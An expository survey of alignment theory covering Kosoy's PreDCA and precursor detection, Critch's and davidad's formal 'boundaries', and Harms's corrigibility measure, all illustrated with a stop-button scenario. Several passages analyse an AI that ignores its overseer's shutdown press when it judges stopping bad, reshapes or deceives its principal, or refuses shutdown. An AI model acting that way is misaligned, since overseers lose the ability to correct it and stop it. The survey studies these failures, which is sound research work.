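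For an AI meant to produce diamond, the designer picks a theory of physics in which diamond is clearly defined. The AI then checks whether the universe is running the computations that simulate a history with plenty of diamond in it. Kosoy and Appel suspect that human values work in a similar way, and that people's brains contain some "theory of people" in place of the theory of physics. They leave open how to treat theories that involve randomness.

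This also gives Alice's goal and the AI's goal the same form, even though she has eyes and hands while the AI has cameras and motors. If the AI can find her program and work out her goal, it can adopt that goal without translating it.

But the theory allows only goals under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. The restriction follows because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so an AI that plans for the worst can't rule out that the universe is running some terrible computation, such as a simulation of a person in agony. Under any goal the principle allows, destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world full of misery does no harm.

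Many people would prefer no world to a sufficiently bad one, so no goal of this kind can fully represent what they want. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." About a year after publication, she still considered this the strongest objection. The objection may matter less in practice than it seems. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI given a version of a person's goal adjusted to fit the principle would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse.

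*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative bridge transform", which starts from only the largest possible sets α. In the two-program example, the button being down then implies that P is running and Q is not. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 but expected it to harm learning in some way, because a more detailed hypothesis would no longer always give a more precise answer about which programs run.

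### How strongly a program pursues a goal

A universe runs an enormous number of programs, and most of them want nothing. To find the agents among them, Kosoy compares what a program does with what random policies would achieve. For a utility function U,

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the program does).

If only 1 in 1,024 random policies matches or beats the program, g is 10 bits. If half of them do, g is 1 bit.

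Simpler policies should get more weight in the random draw. If a thermostat's rule takes 12 bits to write down, it then has a probability of about 2⁻¹², so it can't score much more than 12 bits for any goal. A low score makes sense for a thermostat, but a reader of Kosoy's 2023 research agenda pointed out that a similar measure might also give a low score to a program that searches through every possible plan, because such a program can be very short even though it is extremely capable. Kosoy agreed and said that a realistic version would also have to account for computing time.

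The measure handles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that Alice might want the opposite of everything she seems to want. Suppose she scores 10 bits for the goal of stopping the machinery when there is smoke. More than 99.9 percent of random policies do at least as well as she does at the opposite goal, so she scores less than 0.002 bits for it. The AI therefore concludes that she wants to stop the machinery. This assumes that people tend to pursue what they want rather than avoid it, which few would dispute.

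A second trick from that debate is harder to block. It assigns Alice the utility function "do exactly what Alice does", which nobody satisfies better than she does. PreDCA therefore has to favor simple utility functions, for example by subtracting the length of the function from g. Suppose Alice faces 20 yes-or-no choices about the machinery and, for simplicity, every random policy is equally likely. She acts as the smoke goal requires in 17 of them. About 1 random policy in 776 would do at least as well, so g is 9.6 bits. If the goal takes 6 bits to describe, its score is 3.6 bits. A goal that lists all 20 of her choices has a g of 20 bits but takes at least 20 bits to describe, so its score is zero or less.

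Even so, Alice's choices don't reveal everything she wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) conjectured that a sufficiently good policy determines its utility function almost completely. A reader pointed out that one could change the utility function in situations the best policy never leads to, and that policy would still be the best. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested possible repairs. This matters for Alice because a powerful AI could put her in situations she would never have brought about herself.

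### Who could have stopped the AI from existing?

With running programs and their goals in hand, Kosoy proposed precursor detection, classification and assistance, or PreDCA. The AI goes through the same steps for each hypothesis about the universe:

1. Find the agents that the universe runs.
2. Find the AI's precursors among them.
3. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis.
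4. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
5. Infer their utility functions and combine them into a goal.

The AI then either combines the goals from the different hypotheses or chooses what to do by a vote in which hypotheses that were more probable at the start count for more.

An agent is a precursor if it has at least one policy under which the AI's code would never have run. Alice is a precursor because she could have left the AI switched off. Agents that had no part in building the AI can also qualify, such as a cat that could have chewed through the power cable on the morning of the launch, or perhaps a distant civilization that could have invaded Earth long ago.

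The third step uses this breadth to defend against hostile simulations. If a hypothesis places the AI inside a simulation, whoever runs the simulation could have chosen not to, and is therefore a precursor. The AI can then recognize that the hypothesis contains the wrong kind of maker and reject it. The definition also prevents the AI from creating a person who is easy to please and then serving that person, because an agent whose existence depends on the AI's own policy doesn't count as a precursor.

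But the test for precursors can fail when the AI knows too much about its own history. Suppose its leading hypothesis implies that Alice switched it on. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI has to suppose that she refused. The hypothesis gives her refusal zero probability, so the AI is left with an empty hypothesis, the counterpart of dividing 0 by 0. If the hypothesis instead leaves her choice completely open, the AI plans for the worst case, which may be the one where nobody creates it. Nothing it does would matter in that case, so it couldn't use the hypothesis to decide what to do.

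To repair this, Kosoy runs the test on coarser hypotheses, which make weaker claims than the original and are not much more complicated. The hope is that some of them leave open whether Alice switched the AI on. In a later version, the AI combines all the coarser hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, supposes that Alice refused, and rescales what is left into a proper hypothesis. If the AI's code doesn't run under that hypothesis, Alice is a precursor. The AI can still plan with the original hypothesis.

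Kosoy also suggested a way to identify causes using the bridge transform itself. The AI first finds out which programs are running. It then treats the facts about some group of programs as though they were the physical state, and finally applies the transform again to find which programs affect whether that group runs. By doing this with its own code, the AI could find out which programs made a difference to its existence. Kosoy gave two ways of carrying out the middle step and was not sure which is right.

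The AI would classify precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should be classified as benign, and cats and earlier AIs as irrelevant. Kosoy suggested using g, the computing power available to each agent, and a very rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience. A rough model may be enough because it only has to recognize human minds, not distinguish Alice from Bob.

### Choosing the nearest precursor

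The first version of PreDCA would serve every human precursor, including people long dead. To pick out one user, Kosoy added a test of causal nearness. Within its world model, the AI considers what would happen if one agent acted at random for a while, and measures the mutual information between those actions and what another agent observes. Because nothing else influences the random actions, any mutual information must come from their effect on the observations.

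The user must be someone whom the AI's actions can reach after its launch and whose actions can reach the AI by some time *t*. This loop takes longer for people farther from the AI. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor who completes it for the smallest *t*.

Suppose the AI displays 40 random bits, and each candidate then makes random choices of their own. With invented numbers, the result might look like this, where the last two columns give the smaller of the two flows of information:

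| | AI to agent in a minute | Agent to AI in a minute | Smaller flow in a minute | Smaller flow in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| the cat | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a stranger in another town | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 30 bits |

Choosing the agent with the smallest *t* could select the cat, which might jump at a flicker of the screen and land in front of the camera while Alice is still reading. Classification should exclude the cat, but Kosoy also gives a more precise rule that doesn't depend on classification. The designer fixes a *t* short enough that only the user is in range, and the AI selects the agent who completes the loop at the highest level of mutual information. If the level has to hold in both directions, Alice qualifies at up to 30 bits and the cat at only 1. The *t* has to be short because after a day the stranger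 has received a printed log of the display and sent a long reply, so he ties with Alice.

Kosoy expects the user's observations to carry nearly all the information in the AI's actions, since the user can read every symbol on the display. She is less sure that the AI's observations carry nearly all the information in the user's actions, because the AI's sensors can't pick up every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. A colleague who reads over Alice's shoulder receives all 40 bits but sends nothing back, so the test rightly excludes him.

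A typist would cause more trouble. If Alice dictates to Bob and he reads her the replies, Bob is nearer to the AI than she is, and his keystrokes carry more information than her words do. The test would select Bob, even though everyone in the room knows the AI is meant to serve Alice. The designer therefore has to make sure the right person is alone at the console for the first few minutes, much as QACI requires Alice to be alone during its interval. But PreDCA requires this only to pick out the person, and can then use the AI's whole world model to work out what she wants.

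### Simulators in the user's chair

Kosoy herself listed three weaknesses of PreDCA. First, the definition of a precursor might have serious conceptual flaws, which only more mathematics could rule out. Second, she had no concrete plan for the classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. Third, once the AI is confident that it has identified and understood its precursors, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could make this last problem less serious.

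She also warned that the nearness test does not replace the filter for hostile simulations, because a simulation might be arranged to put a malign agent where the user should be. The simulator would then pass as the nearest precursor. The physicalist theory should at least make such hypotheses less dominant. Kosoy and Appel argue that when the true hypothesis no longer needs a long bridge rule, simulators can't gain an overwhelming advantage by offering a shorter one.

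Kosoy then conjectured that the filter might be unnecessary. Her idea resembled Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior who know each other's conclusions can't knowingly disagree. If Alice and the AI live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, and start from similar priors, they should arrive at compatible beliefs. A simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed simulation of Alice, so she would have as much reason as the AI to believe in it. Every hypothesis the AI ended up with would then contain Alice as the user.

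Kosoy acknowledged two gaps in the argument. A crude imitation of Alice might be enough for a simulation, so the AI might have to recognize coarse versions of a user. The theorem might also require Alice and the AI to already have similar utility functions, in which case it would assume what it is supposed to establish.

A reader objected that the argument makes it harder, but not impossible, for simulators to take the user's place. Any realistic AI would use shortcuts to compare hypotheses imperfectly, and something hostile in those shortcuts could favor hypotheses that get the human slightly wrong in exactly the ways that matter. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. She hoped for a theorem that excludes the bad hypotheses completely, but left its exact assumptions to future work. The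 reader accepted this reply. It makes sense for the system Kosoy has in mind, but it offers little protection to a designer who starts from a large neural network, which comes with no such proof.

### Physicalist superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol physicalist superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a hypothesized protocol for reliably learning the user's values and acting on them. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her research program would lead to a solution, but wrote that most of the work remained and that the solution might not arrive in time. In a later review, she wrote that the agenda still had more open problems ready to work on than researchers available.

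Marcus Ogren works on the theory and is married to Kosoy, as he disclosed in his review. He thinks that some variant could become an AI with proven alignment, given enough time and some assumptions about human psychology. He values the current version mainly as a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called physicalist superimitation a proposed solution. Its contribution was to the underlying theory, and its definitions cover only finite collections of programs and physical states.

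Kosoy has also sketched what learning would mean for such an AI. It can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments do irreversible damage. With enough computing power, it could learn what programs return if running them has no significant side effects.

### The maker at the stop button

In case A, Alice decides to stop the machinery. If her program had returned "wait", the button would have stayed up. In cases B and C, the fall and the robot arm push the button down no matter what her program returns. The bridge transform is designed to detect whether the button depends on her program's output, without anyone first having to mark the boundary of her body or list her possible actions.

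Identifying Alice is difficult because the universe runs many programs that could plausibly count as her. One returns her decisions, another returns the movements of her hand, including stumbles, and a third returns whatever she and Bob do together. All three are running and could have prevented the AI. The program that includes stumbles should have a slightly lower g, because a stumble serves no goal, but a rare stumble would hardly change the score. The team of Alice and Bob might even score higher than Alice alone.

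An AI running PreDCA could also identify Alice's decision and still not obey it, because it pursues the utility function it inferred from her and gives the button no special authority. If it is confident that stopping would be bad by her own standards, it can recognize the press in case A as entirely deliberate and keep the machinery running. A designer who wants the AI to stop exactly when Alice decides it should would have to add that requirement separately, or hope that she cares enough about being obeyed for it to appear in her utility function.

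In case D, this helps her. The AI knows the fire isn't real, so her press shows what she believes rather than what she values. The AI also can't produce its own orders by deceiving her, because its goal doesn't come from the button.

The impostor in case E was probably a precursor too, because he could have cut the power before the launch. But if he takes over the console a year later, he was not the nearest precursor in the AI's first minutes, so the AI goes on serving Alice. If he was at the console during the launch, the AI serves him from then on. An exact copy of Alice runs the same program but has received different inputs since the copying. The AI would infer one utility function for both. When one presses the button and the other tells the AI to carry on, it can treat them as two people who want the same things but have different information.

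Kosoy claims an advantage in case F, where the AI has reshaped Alice's views over a year. Only the original Alice counts as a precursor, because the reshaped one is a result of the AI's actions. The AI therefore gains nothing by making her easier to satisfy. If she presses the button because of her new aims, the AI will also ignore those aims.

This depends on treating the reshaped Alice as a new program. That would be natural if the AI had operated on her brain, but it might only have chosen which articles she read. A program that turns perceptions into actions already covers what Alice would do after reading three hundred slanted articles, so after reading them she is still running the original program, with a longer history of inputs. She is then the same precursor, and her behavior after the persuasion counts towards the utility function that the AI infers. If each change in her brain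 creates a new program, the AI must also disregard the Alice who has changed her values after a year of honest thought. Inferring what she wants only from what she did before the launch would avoid the question and exclude the effects of the AI's persuasion, but the AI could then never learn from Alice that it had misunderstood her.

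## Approximate boundaries and what it is to cross them (from 2022)

Kosoy's scheme protects Alice only as well as the AI infers what she wants. In a series of posts in 2022, the alignment researcher Andrew Critch started instead with the boundary between a person and her surroundings and left her preferences for later. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, which collects this work, quotes his view that boundaries are probably a better basis than preferences or utility functions for a good working relationship between humanity and AI. An AI that respected Alice's boundary would keep out of her body and mind even if it didn't know what she wanted.

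Critch's boundary, unlike an exact Markov blanket, only has to hold approximately, and he measures how far it fails.

### Four parts of the world

Like Biehl, Critch models the world as a Markov chain. At every step *t*, he divides the complete state of the world into four parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| V, the viscera | the inside of the living system | Alice's brain and organs |
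| A, the active boundary | the parts of the boundary that the inside mainly controls | her muscles, hands and voice |
| P, the passive boundary | the parts of the boundary that the environment mainly controls | her retinas, eardrums and skin |
| E, the environment | everything else | the button, the robot arm, Bob |

Every detail of the world must belong to exactly one of the four parts. The two halves of the boundary closely resemble Friston's active and sensory states. From one step to the next, the environment must not act directly on Alice's brain or muscles, and her brain must not act directly on her senses or the environment.

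Scott Garrabrant admired the definition but doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs clearly to A or P, since the inside and the environment may both control it, or neither may. A hand, for example, normally belongs to A, but while a robot arm grips it, the arm controls it. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, as measured by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

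### Infiltration and exfiltration

Two quantities measure the leaks. Infiltration is the information that gets in without passing through the senses, and exfiltration is the information that gets out without passing through the muscles:

Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ).

Each I is a conditional mutual information. The first is the number of bits of information the environment provides about Alice's next inner state and action, given her present inner state, action and perception. Agg combines the values from each step into one number, such as their average or maximum. If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect.

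For a small example, let the inside and the environment be one bit each. The environment's bit is a fresh fair coin toss at every step. With probability 0.1, the inside copies it directly, bypassing the boundary, and otherwise the inside is a coin toss of its own. The two bits match with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the leak is

1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits per step.

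Critch did not think the length of a step was crucial, but it affects what counts as a leak. If a step lasts a minute and Bob shouts "fire" five seconds into it, the shout changes Alice's mind before the next step begins. Her senses had not registered the shout at the start of the minute, so the formula counts ordinary hearing as infiltration. With very short steps, the formula can miss actual infiltration. If a robot arm grips Alice's hand and pushes it, her skin registers the pressure a moment before the hand moves, so the push enters through the passive boundary and does not count as a leak.

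### A decision rule that has to last

A rock also has an inside and an outside, so Critch further requires that the inside and boundary of a living system together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement in existence. He represents this process with a decision rule *r* that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule does not take E as an input, so it can describe Alice perfectly only if nothing leaks in.

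Critch scores a rule by how badly it describes what actually happens. One of the scores he suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. With this score, the error at each step splits into two parts:

error of *r* = infiltration + error of *r* in using V, A and P.

The second part could help with case B, where Alice stumbles onto the button. Once her shoe has slipped, gravity pulls her down, and since gravity never varies, it carries no information. The fall may therefore cause little infiltration. But a rule that describes Alice as choosing her movements will predict the fall badly. This works only if the designer restricts the rules to something like deliberate choice, because a large enough neural network could learn to predict her falls too.

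A rule fits Alice over a period if its total error during that period stays small. This requires that her boundary stay fairly intact and that her own choices not bring the rule to an end. If she walks into the machinery, for example, the rule soon stops describing anything. The fit also depends on her environment, for which Critch defines a matching "situation rule" that works while the surroundings stay hospitable. Alice doesn't have to choose well. Critch thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough, whereas Friston treats them as minimizing a quantity.

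### Do bits measure how far someone is overridden?

The leak of 0.007 bits came from a constant slight influence on the inside. Now suppose that Alice wants to keep her hand up, but at one step in 1,700 a robot arm forces it down without warning, within that step. This leak is also about 0.007 bits per step, even though the arm takes over her hand completely when it strikes. Taking the maximum over time doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the formula averages over everything that could happen at each step, and the arm could strike at any step.

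A more thorough takeover can produce even less infiltration. If someone bolts Alice's hand to the button and it stays there in every possible history, the bolt never varies, so knowing about it adds no information about her hand, and the infiltration from the bolt is zero.

The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes an injection of harmless saline, which violates a person's boundary, from an injection of deadly poison, which destroys it, and argues that preventing the second matters more. Both injections cross the same skin and could carry the same number of bits. Critch's requirement that the decision rule persist does distinguish them, because only the poison stops Alice from making decisions.

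### From a leak to a prohibition

Chris Lakin, who organized workshops on the subject, turned the measurement into a moral rule. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Light that reaches Alice's brain through her eyes is not a violation. He gives airborne viruses as an example of a leak and notes that people already try to reduce such leaks and would gladly improve their immunity if it were cheap. Exfiltration corresponds to a loss of privacy, as when somebody reads Alice's mind without waiting for her to speak.

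David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, wants to use boundaries as a minimum standard for powerful AI. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* describes his hope that a short list of prohibitions could prevent extinction without having to capture everything people value. An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is the simplest version that works. The prohibitions would cover violence and pandemics, which cross people's boundaries. They would probably not require an AI to cure cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

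In a discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad explained "piercing" a boundary more carefully by comparing two models of a person. The first is an abstract model in which influence passes only through the usual channels. The second divides the world into the same parts but allows any influence to cross. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the action.

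Suppose the abstract model assigns probability 0.01 to Alice's hand coming down when she has not decided to press. If a robot arm then pushes her hand down, the surprisal is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, under the abstract model and close to zero under a model that includes the arm's grip. The gap of about 6.6 bits is specific to this push, so an AI could count it against that single action. But the gap measures how far the event departs from the abstract model, not how much Alice minds, so an arm that made her scratch her nose could score the same.

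A reader tested the idea on seven actions, and davidad ruled on each:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| distracting someone by speaking | probably not | speech uses the ordinary senses, unless the sound does damage |
| destroying all of someone's food | almost surely not | the AI needs separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
| withholding a cure from a dying person | definitely not | failing to help is not an impact |
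| enclosing someone's house in concrete | probably | people can normally walk to nearby streets |
| giving someone food they would have bought | probably not | they can still refuse it |
| offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an ad | definitely not | it exploits a tendency that the trader did not corrupt |
| showing the ad | maybe | it depends on whether the ad works as ordinary human persuasion does |

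Starving someone may be as deadly as stabbing them, and davidad accepts that the rule has to come with others. One of his earlier formulations, for an AI that acts as a night watchman, scores each citizen on both boundary violations and shortfalls in basic resources, where zero means all is well. The AI's utility is the worst score of any citizen. If Alice scores −8, Bob 0 and Carol −1, the utility is −8. The watchman could raise it to −5 by improving Alice's score to −5 while lowering Bob's and Carol's to −4 each, although the total would fall from −9 to −13. So this version would let an AI violate some people's boundaries to protect someone else's. Lakin disagrees with giving an AI the task of minimizing violations.

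### Consent, lies and persuasion

A boundary can be crossed without being violated, as when a surgeon cuts the skin of a patient who wants the operation. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. He doesn't count this as a violation, because each cell's decision rule keeps operating and leads it to open. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad said that without a protocol for such crossings, an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon. He would prefer Critch's fuller idea of boundary protocols to his own simpler one, but did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

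Deception is harder to exclude. As with an exact Markov blanket, the false fire in case D enters through Alice's senses like a real one, so the infiltration is zero. Her decision rule also operates throughout. If Alice normally presses the button when she sees a fire, davidad's abstract model correctly predicts that she will press it here too. One reader of Lakin's post objected that closing the side channels helps little if an attacker can take someone over through the ordinary ones.

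Davidad called persuasion a weak point of the concept. An image or sound that pushes the senses outside their normal working range would cross the boundary, but ordinary advertising would not, though he considered it bad too. He suggested two additional rules. One would forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, with weaker AIs checking every proposed action for hidden messages. This would make such a system useless as Alice's assistant. The other would use a separate criterion for deception, which requires the AI to model what Alice believes. The boundary approach was meant to avoid looking inside her mind in this way.

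Even cell membranes raise this problem. As another reader pointed out, a cell generally takes viruses in, much as it takes in nutrients, rather than having its membrane torn. Critch's persistence requirement helps distinguish the two cases, since a fed cell keeps running its decision rule and a hijacked cell may not. It doesn't help with the false fire, because Alice will be just as able to make decisions tomorrow.

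Other critics describe ways an agent could harm people from a distance. One imagines an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. This might count as a broken promise, and Lakin considered treating it as theft. Another describes an attacker who creates and torments minds that a man called Steve would care about, without ever telling him. It is hard to see how a rule about Steve's boundary could forbid this, since the attacker never touches him or changes anything he perceives.

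### A boundary around something that moves

Sam Eisenstat raised a more technical objection, which Abram Demski published in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). Suppose the AI's world model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. Alice is at the console at noon. A minute later, she will be in the canteen if the lunch bell rings and still at the console if it doesn't. Drawing a boundary around her requires choosing a fixed set of these variables.

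If the set includes both places at 12:01, it contains Alice and also either empty air or whoever has taken her chair. If it includes neither, it leaves her out. If it includes only the canteen, it contains her only on days when the bell rings. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* makes the same argument with a grasshopper that may hop either way. Waiting to see which way it hops doesn't help, because whether a set is a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the values. Once the AI knows every value, any set of variables is trivially a blanket, because nothing is left to learn.

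If the modeler gives Alice a variable of her own that tracks her wherever she goes, the model already contains Alice, and the blanket isn't needed to find her.

John Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to blankets made of the model's original variables. A blanket can be any quantity that makes one part of the world independent of another, including one that the AI has to calculate from the whole state of the factory, such as "the temperature of Alice's skin, wherever she is". Critch's definition also allows this, because it uses a function to extract the boundary from the complete state of the world. Demski then marked the post as "no longer endorsed". A later, milder note says that the argument relied on the mistaken assumption that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

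In a further comment, Wentworth called a more general version of the objection "basically-correct" and said that the simplest setup lacks some piece to do with where the agent is. Demski answered that one can define quantities like skin temperature, and know that they form a blanket, without knowing where the skin is. He suspected that the real loss was in the causal structure, because an arbitrary calculated quantity lacks the arrows that show what goes in and out across a cut through a causal graph.

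"The temperature of the air next to Alice" shows the difficulty. This quantity jumps when she walks from the cold yard into the boiler room, although no air has become warmer. A causal graph of such quantities would need an arrow from her leg movements to the air temperature. One commenter proposed building a high-level causal model whose interventions must match interventions in the underlying physics. This seems like the right kind of fix, but it also needs a way to choose the high-level quantities, and choosing them well is most of the difficulty in finding Alice.

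Critch's definition also relies on a single clock for the whole world, which davidad called clearly inadequate. He would replace the clock with an ordering based only on which events can influence which others. Garrabrant wants to remove time from the definition altogether.

### Alice as the rows of a matrix

Garrabrant had already introduced a way to separate an agent from its environment without mentioning space or time. A Cartesian frame, which he described in 2020, is a matrix. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each entry is the world that results. For Alice it might look like this:

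| | Nothing unusual happens | Alice stumbles onto the button | The wire is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice decides to press | machinery stops | machinery stops | machinery runs |
| Alice decides to wait | machinery runs | machinery stops | machinery runs |

Alice can ensure an outcome if some row contains only that outcome. Here she can ensure neither outcome. If nobody could cut the wire, pressing would ensure that the machinery stops, and if she never stumbled, waiting would ensure that it runs.

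The same worlds can also be described with other frames. If a modeler moves the stumble from the columns to the rows, falling on the button becomes one of Alice's options. Demski and Garrabrant had objected to theories that build in one fixed division between agent and environment. With frames, a modeler can at least write down several divisions and compare them. Critch described his definition as similar to a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent further divided into a boundary and an inside.

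A frame clearly distinguishes a decision from a fall, but only after someone has put the decision in the rows and the fall in the columns. One could also write a frame whose rows are the positions of a boiler valve. Demski did not think that Cartesian frames solved the problem of the moving grasshopper either.

### Which histories count?

Infiltration is an average over possible histories of the world, so its size depends on how probable each history is. In the earlier example, the environment's bit was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak was 0.0072 bits. If the bit is 1 99 percent of the time, the leak falls to 0.0003 bits, and if it is always 1, the leak is zero. The connection is the same in all three cases, since forcing the bit from 0 to 1 would still raise the probability that the inside is 1 from 0.45 to 0.55.

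A later critic ran into this problem when considering how to apply Critch's formulas to Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. If every history has one glider crossing an empty world, many arbitrary divisions of that world leak very little. Histories in which the glider meets bullets and other creatures would show which boundaries are false, but someone has to decide which of these histories to include. The critic concluded that they should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and that a test for boundaries should intervene on those mechanisms, as Kenton and colleagues do.

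This objection matters more if an AI uses its own beliefs as the distribution. If the AI is certain it will push Alice's hand down, it assigns probability only to histories in which it does. It then calculates that its arm carries no information about her hand, so the infiltration is zero. A measure based on interventions would detect the push, because the hand would have stayed up if the arm had not moved. Davidad's version also depends on what would have happened without the action, so it avoids this problem as long as nobody retrains the abstract model to expect the push.

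### Boundaries in a working system

Davidad's larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would confine a very capable AI and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks. Each plan would have to verifiably meet safety criteria, including one against violating people's boundaries. At the time of the 2024 dialogue, Lakin put the British government's funding for this work at about £50 million over three years. Boundaries were still being discussed in workshops, and Davidad had not decided whether to build them into how the AI constructs its world model or to have people construct the model and mark the boundaries afterwards.

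In the later simulations, Beck and Ramstead, and separately LuValle and colleagues, looked for boundaries or measured influence across them, but neither group tested a rule against crossing one.

In the stop-button example, such a rule would limit what the AI may do to Alice but wouldn't determine which presses it should obey. In case C, the rule forbids the AI to push her hand down, but if Bob's robot pushes it, the AI still has to decide whether the press counts as an order. In case E, the rule protects the impostor and the copy just as it protects Alice, which suits a rule meant for everyone but doesn't identify the AI's principal. However, Davidad suggested that boundaries could help to identify the humans in a world model, so that the AI would treat them as players in a cooperative game even if it could predict them well enough to regard them as part of the environment.

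Critch's most direct statement about case F is that an AI should not interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it, by disturbing her perceptions, actions or thoughts. That plainly covers both a year of slanted articles and the false fire of case D. But his formulas for leakage cover neither, because Alice reads the articles with her own eyes.

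## Whom a trained system takes as its principal (from 2024)

Critch wanted to stop an AI from interfering with a person's thinking about whether to correct it. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, went further and proposed that an AI's only goal should be to help a person correct it. The AI would empower that person, its principal, to fix flaws in its design, its reasoning and the results of its actions. Alignment researchers call such an AI corrigible. Harms wants no second goal, because an AI that also aims to make paperclips would have a reason to resist any correction that would lead it to make fewer.

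The person the AI tries to keep in control then depends on whom it takes to be its principal. If it identifies Bob as that person, it will work just as hard to keep him in control.

### What counts as the principal?

Harms raised this question himself and answered it with an informal ontology. The last column applies it to the factory.

| Notion | Harms's description | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
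| agent | a system with something like values, which takes in information and acts on it, and which persists while its beliefs, possessions and body change | Alice, Bob and the AI, but not the boiler |
| action | behavior meant to influence the outside world, whether deliberate or automatic | a press out of habit, but not a fall |
| thought | processing inside the agent | Alice making up her mind |
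| consequence | whatever depends counterfactually on the action, in expectation | the machinery stopping |
| freedom | the absence of outside constraint, and of outside control over the agent's values or information processing | missing if a robot arm pushes her hand, or if the AI deceives or reshapes her |

These descriptions fit cases B, C, D and F quite well. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, they also count Alice's six o'clock habit as her own action. But they rely on phrases such as "meant to influence", which are about as hard to turn into a program as "comes from the person's own will".

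They also say little about case E. The AI has to identify at least one other agent as its principal, but Bob, the impostor and the copy are all agents. Harms adds that an agent can lose its identity if something disrupts its values enough. An AI that changed Alice drastically could then conclude that its principal no longer existed.

### A measure of power

Harms also tried to put the idea into mathematics. His causal graph has four variables: the environment *x*, which includes the AI's behavior; the principal's values *v*, which score every outcome; her action *a*; and the part of the world at stake, *d*. Her power in a given situation is

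localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The first term is the average value, by her standards, of what happens when she acts on her own values. The second is the average when she acts on other values, *v′*, drawn at random. In both terms, anything that depends directly on her values, rather than on her action, is given only *v′*.

Harms gives the example of a queen ordering dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90 percent of the time and cake and broccoli 5 percent each. If she chose based on randomly drawn values instead, dinner would be worth 13.3 to her on average.

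| What the servants do | Average value of her dinner | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| always bring what she ordered | 70 | 56.7 |
| ignore the order, read her face and bring her favorite | 80 | 0 |

In the last row, Alice eats best but has no power, because her order makes no difference. An AI that worked out her wishes but ignored the stop button would also leave her powerless, however well it served her.

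To score an AI's policy π, Harms averages power over many possible values, giving simple ones more weight. Empowerment is the power the principal has under π minus what she would have under π₀, the policy of doing nothing. The full measure is

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)),

where *sim* compares the principal's likely values under the two policies. It is 1 if they are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge. One version is *e* to the power of minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

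This last factor is meant to deter the AI from reshaping Alice, as it does in case F, but a large enough gain in her empowerment can outweigh it. Suppose that she would be equally likely to put safety or output first if the AI did nothing, and that a year of slanted articles makes the odds nine to one. The similarity then falls to 0.69, so the AI still scores higher by reshaping her if that raises her empowerment by more than about 45 percent.

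Harms considered the measure wrong and incomplete from the start. It penalizes a conversation about the history of philosophy if that changes Alice's values. A reader pointed out that it also discourages the AI from protecting her from manipulation by others, and Harms agreed. It does not cover how an AI with a faulty world model should behave, whether to warn Alice of results she has not foreseen, or what to do if she dies. If the AI weighs every moment equally, it may keep following Monday's order after she changes her mind on Tuesday, or refuse to shut down because she might need it later. Harms suggested giving the present moment more weight but left the details open.

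The measure doesn't help to find Alice either, because its graph includes "the principal's values" and "the principal's actions" as variables from the beginning, just as CIRL includes the human as a player.

### Why Harms withdrew it

In 2025 Harms reported a worse flaw in his measure: an AI that maximized it would have a reason to ruin the world. He said no other reader seemed to have noticed it.

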